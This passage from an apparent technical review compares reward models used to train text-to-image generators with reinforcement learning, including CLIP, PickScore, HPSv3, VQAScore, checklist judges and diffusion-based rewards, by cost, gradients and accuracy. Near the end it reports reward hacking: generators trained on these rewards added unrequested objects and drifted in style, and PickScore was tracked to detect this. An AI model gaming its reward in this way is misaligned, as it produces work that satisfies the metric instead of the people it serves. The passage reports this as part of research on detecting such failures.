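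In the final recipe, the version trained with the Arena model was ahead of the PickScore version by 3.4 points in Gemini's evaluation but behind by 5.1 in GPT-5.4's. With a separate judge checking the content, PickScore, a CLIP model tuned on about half a million choices in 2023, was therefore roughly as useful as the Arena model, which has 27 billion parameters and was trained on ten times as many votes.

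A judge can also write its own criteria. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to list criteria for a given prompt, weight them, and score two images from 0 to 4 on each. The image with the higher weighted total wins. This makes the decision easier to inspect, but because the model scores images in pairs, comparing every pair in a group of 24 would take 276 calls. CLIP needs only 24 passes through its image encoder.

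### Cost, speed and gradients

| Reward | Size of the scoring model | Work per image | Gradient to the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.3 billion parameters (ViT-L/14 image encoder) | one pass, with the prompt encoded once | yes |
| HPSv3 | 7 billion | one pass with prompt and image | yes, at a higher cost |
| VQAScore | 11 billion in the largest common version | one pass with prompt and image | possible in principle |
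| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL rewards | not stated | written reasoning and a score from each model | not through the remote service |
| Content checklist | 27 billion | about 18 questions, answered in batches | no |

A CLIP score takes the least compute of the options, but scoring is only part of the compute that training needs. In the FLUX.2-dev study, a full run generates 172,800 images and requires up to about 3.1 million checklist answers. Each image also takes ten passes through a generator with 32 billion parameters, so training would still take a lot of compute even if scoring took none. The Qwen team runs its reward models on separate servers and scores finished images while the generator makes the next ones, so training spends almost no time waiting for scores.

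Reward gradients matter less than they did in 2023, because GRPO and similar methods need only the value of the reward. Memory is the main obstacle for developers who want to use gradients. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used HPSv3's gradient to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which shows that a large model with a scoring head can provide a gradient. A judge that writes out its reasoning first can't easily provide one, because choosing each word interrupts the gradient calculation.

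Checklists are an inefficient way to judge how an image looks. When the June study replaced PickScore with a list of aesthetic questions, training took roughly ten times as much computation and the win rate fell by 1.7 points.

### Where contrastive encoders remain

Qwen-Image-2.0 uses CLIP in the first stage of training, where one of eight filters on the raw image-text pairs discards those with a low CLIP score. CLIP suits this step because scoring so many pairs takes little compute, and because most of the errors are captions that have little to do with the picture, which CLIP detects well. But the filter can introduce CLIP's social biases into the data, as Hong, Kohno and colleagues found for web data.

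Contrastive encoders also serve as independent checks. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?*, trained an image editor on HPSv3 and a realism reward, then used SigLIP to test whether the results still matched a description of the intended edit. The HPSv3 score rose from 5.3 to 15.0, while SigLIP's cosine rose only from 0.0769 to 0.0788. Part of that small gain came from the wording of the descriptions, since the cosine reached 0.0777 with the user's original instruction as the text. This is some evidence that the edits did not drift from the request, but little evidence that they followed it much better.

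Liu and colleagues tracked PickScore during training, without optimising for it, to detect reward hacking. Researchers still use the plain CLIP score as a baseline and as a second reward alongside HPS.

### The encoder inside the judge

Many vision-language models process images through an encoder trained like CLIP. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRM* that this limits them as judges. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to keep what distinguishes one caption from another, so the encoder may discard information about composition, texture and damaged structure, which even a larger language model can't recover.

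Their alternative starts from a diffusion model, because they reasoned that a network that can produce fine detail must represent it internally. They removed the last three layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, added a scoring head and trained the resulting model on 1.4 million preference pairs. It predicted human choices better than a similarly sized version of HPSv3 on all four test sets, with 74.0% against 66.3% on HPDv3. The full 7-billion-parameter HPSv3 was better on three of the four.

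The diffusion training clearly helped. At the same image resolution, a copy that started from random weights reached 59.3% on HPDv3 after one pass through the data, against 71.9% for the pretrained one. But this doesn't show that the encoder limits vision-language judges, since the two kinds of model differ in many other ways and the test sets don't isolate fine structure.

Other evidence suggests that the encoder loses less information than the argument implies. The 11-billion-parameter VQAScore model uses a CLIP image encoder, yet it picked the right image far more often than CLIP did in Miranda and colleagues' test. Its language model receives the encoder's vectors for separate image patches, which hold more information than CLIP's single embedding. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given a carefully worded question, chose the undamaged image in about 80% of Hong, Kao and colleagues' pairs. Some of these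 models' apparent blindness may therefore come from how developers train and prompt them.

A diffusion-based reward can also score an unfinished, noisy image. Zhang and colleagues use this to reward each denoising step separately, instead of giving every step the score of the final picture. On HPDv3, the reward's accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 73.0% halfway through the noise schedule, and to 65.1% three quarters of the way towards pure noise. Training this way reached a given reward about 3.5 times faster than ordinary GRPO, measured in GPU hours. The comparison used automatic scores and no human ratings.

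Liu and colleagues also train their reward on noisy images, but tell it to be less certain as the noise increases:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (r(a) − r(b)) / √(2(2σ² + 0.01)) )

σ is the noise level, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A score gap of 0.2 between two clean images implies a 92% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. At σ = 0.5, the same gap implies a 58% chance.

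Their reward scores images in the compressed representation where the generator makes them, without first decoding them into pixels. Compared with HPSv3, this cut the computation for the reward by 71% and peak memory during a training step by 51%. They did not make the same comparison with a dual encoder. The reward works only with generators that share the same compressed representation, and it may miss flaws that appear only in the pixels. It too led to reward hacking in long training runs, with unrequested objects and gradual changes of style.
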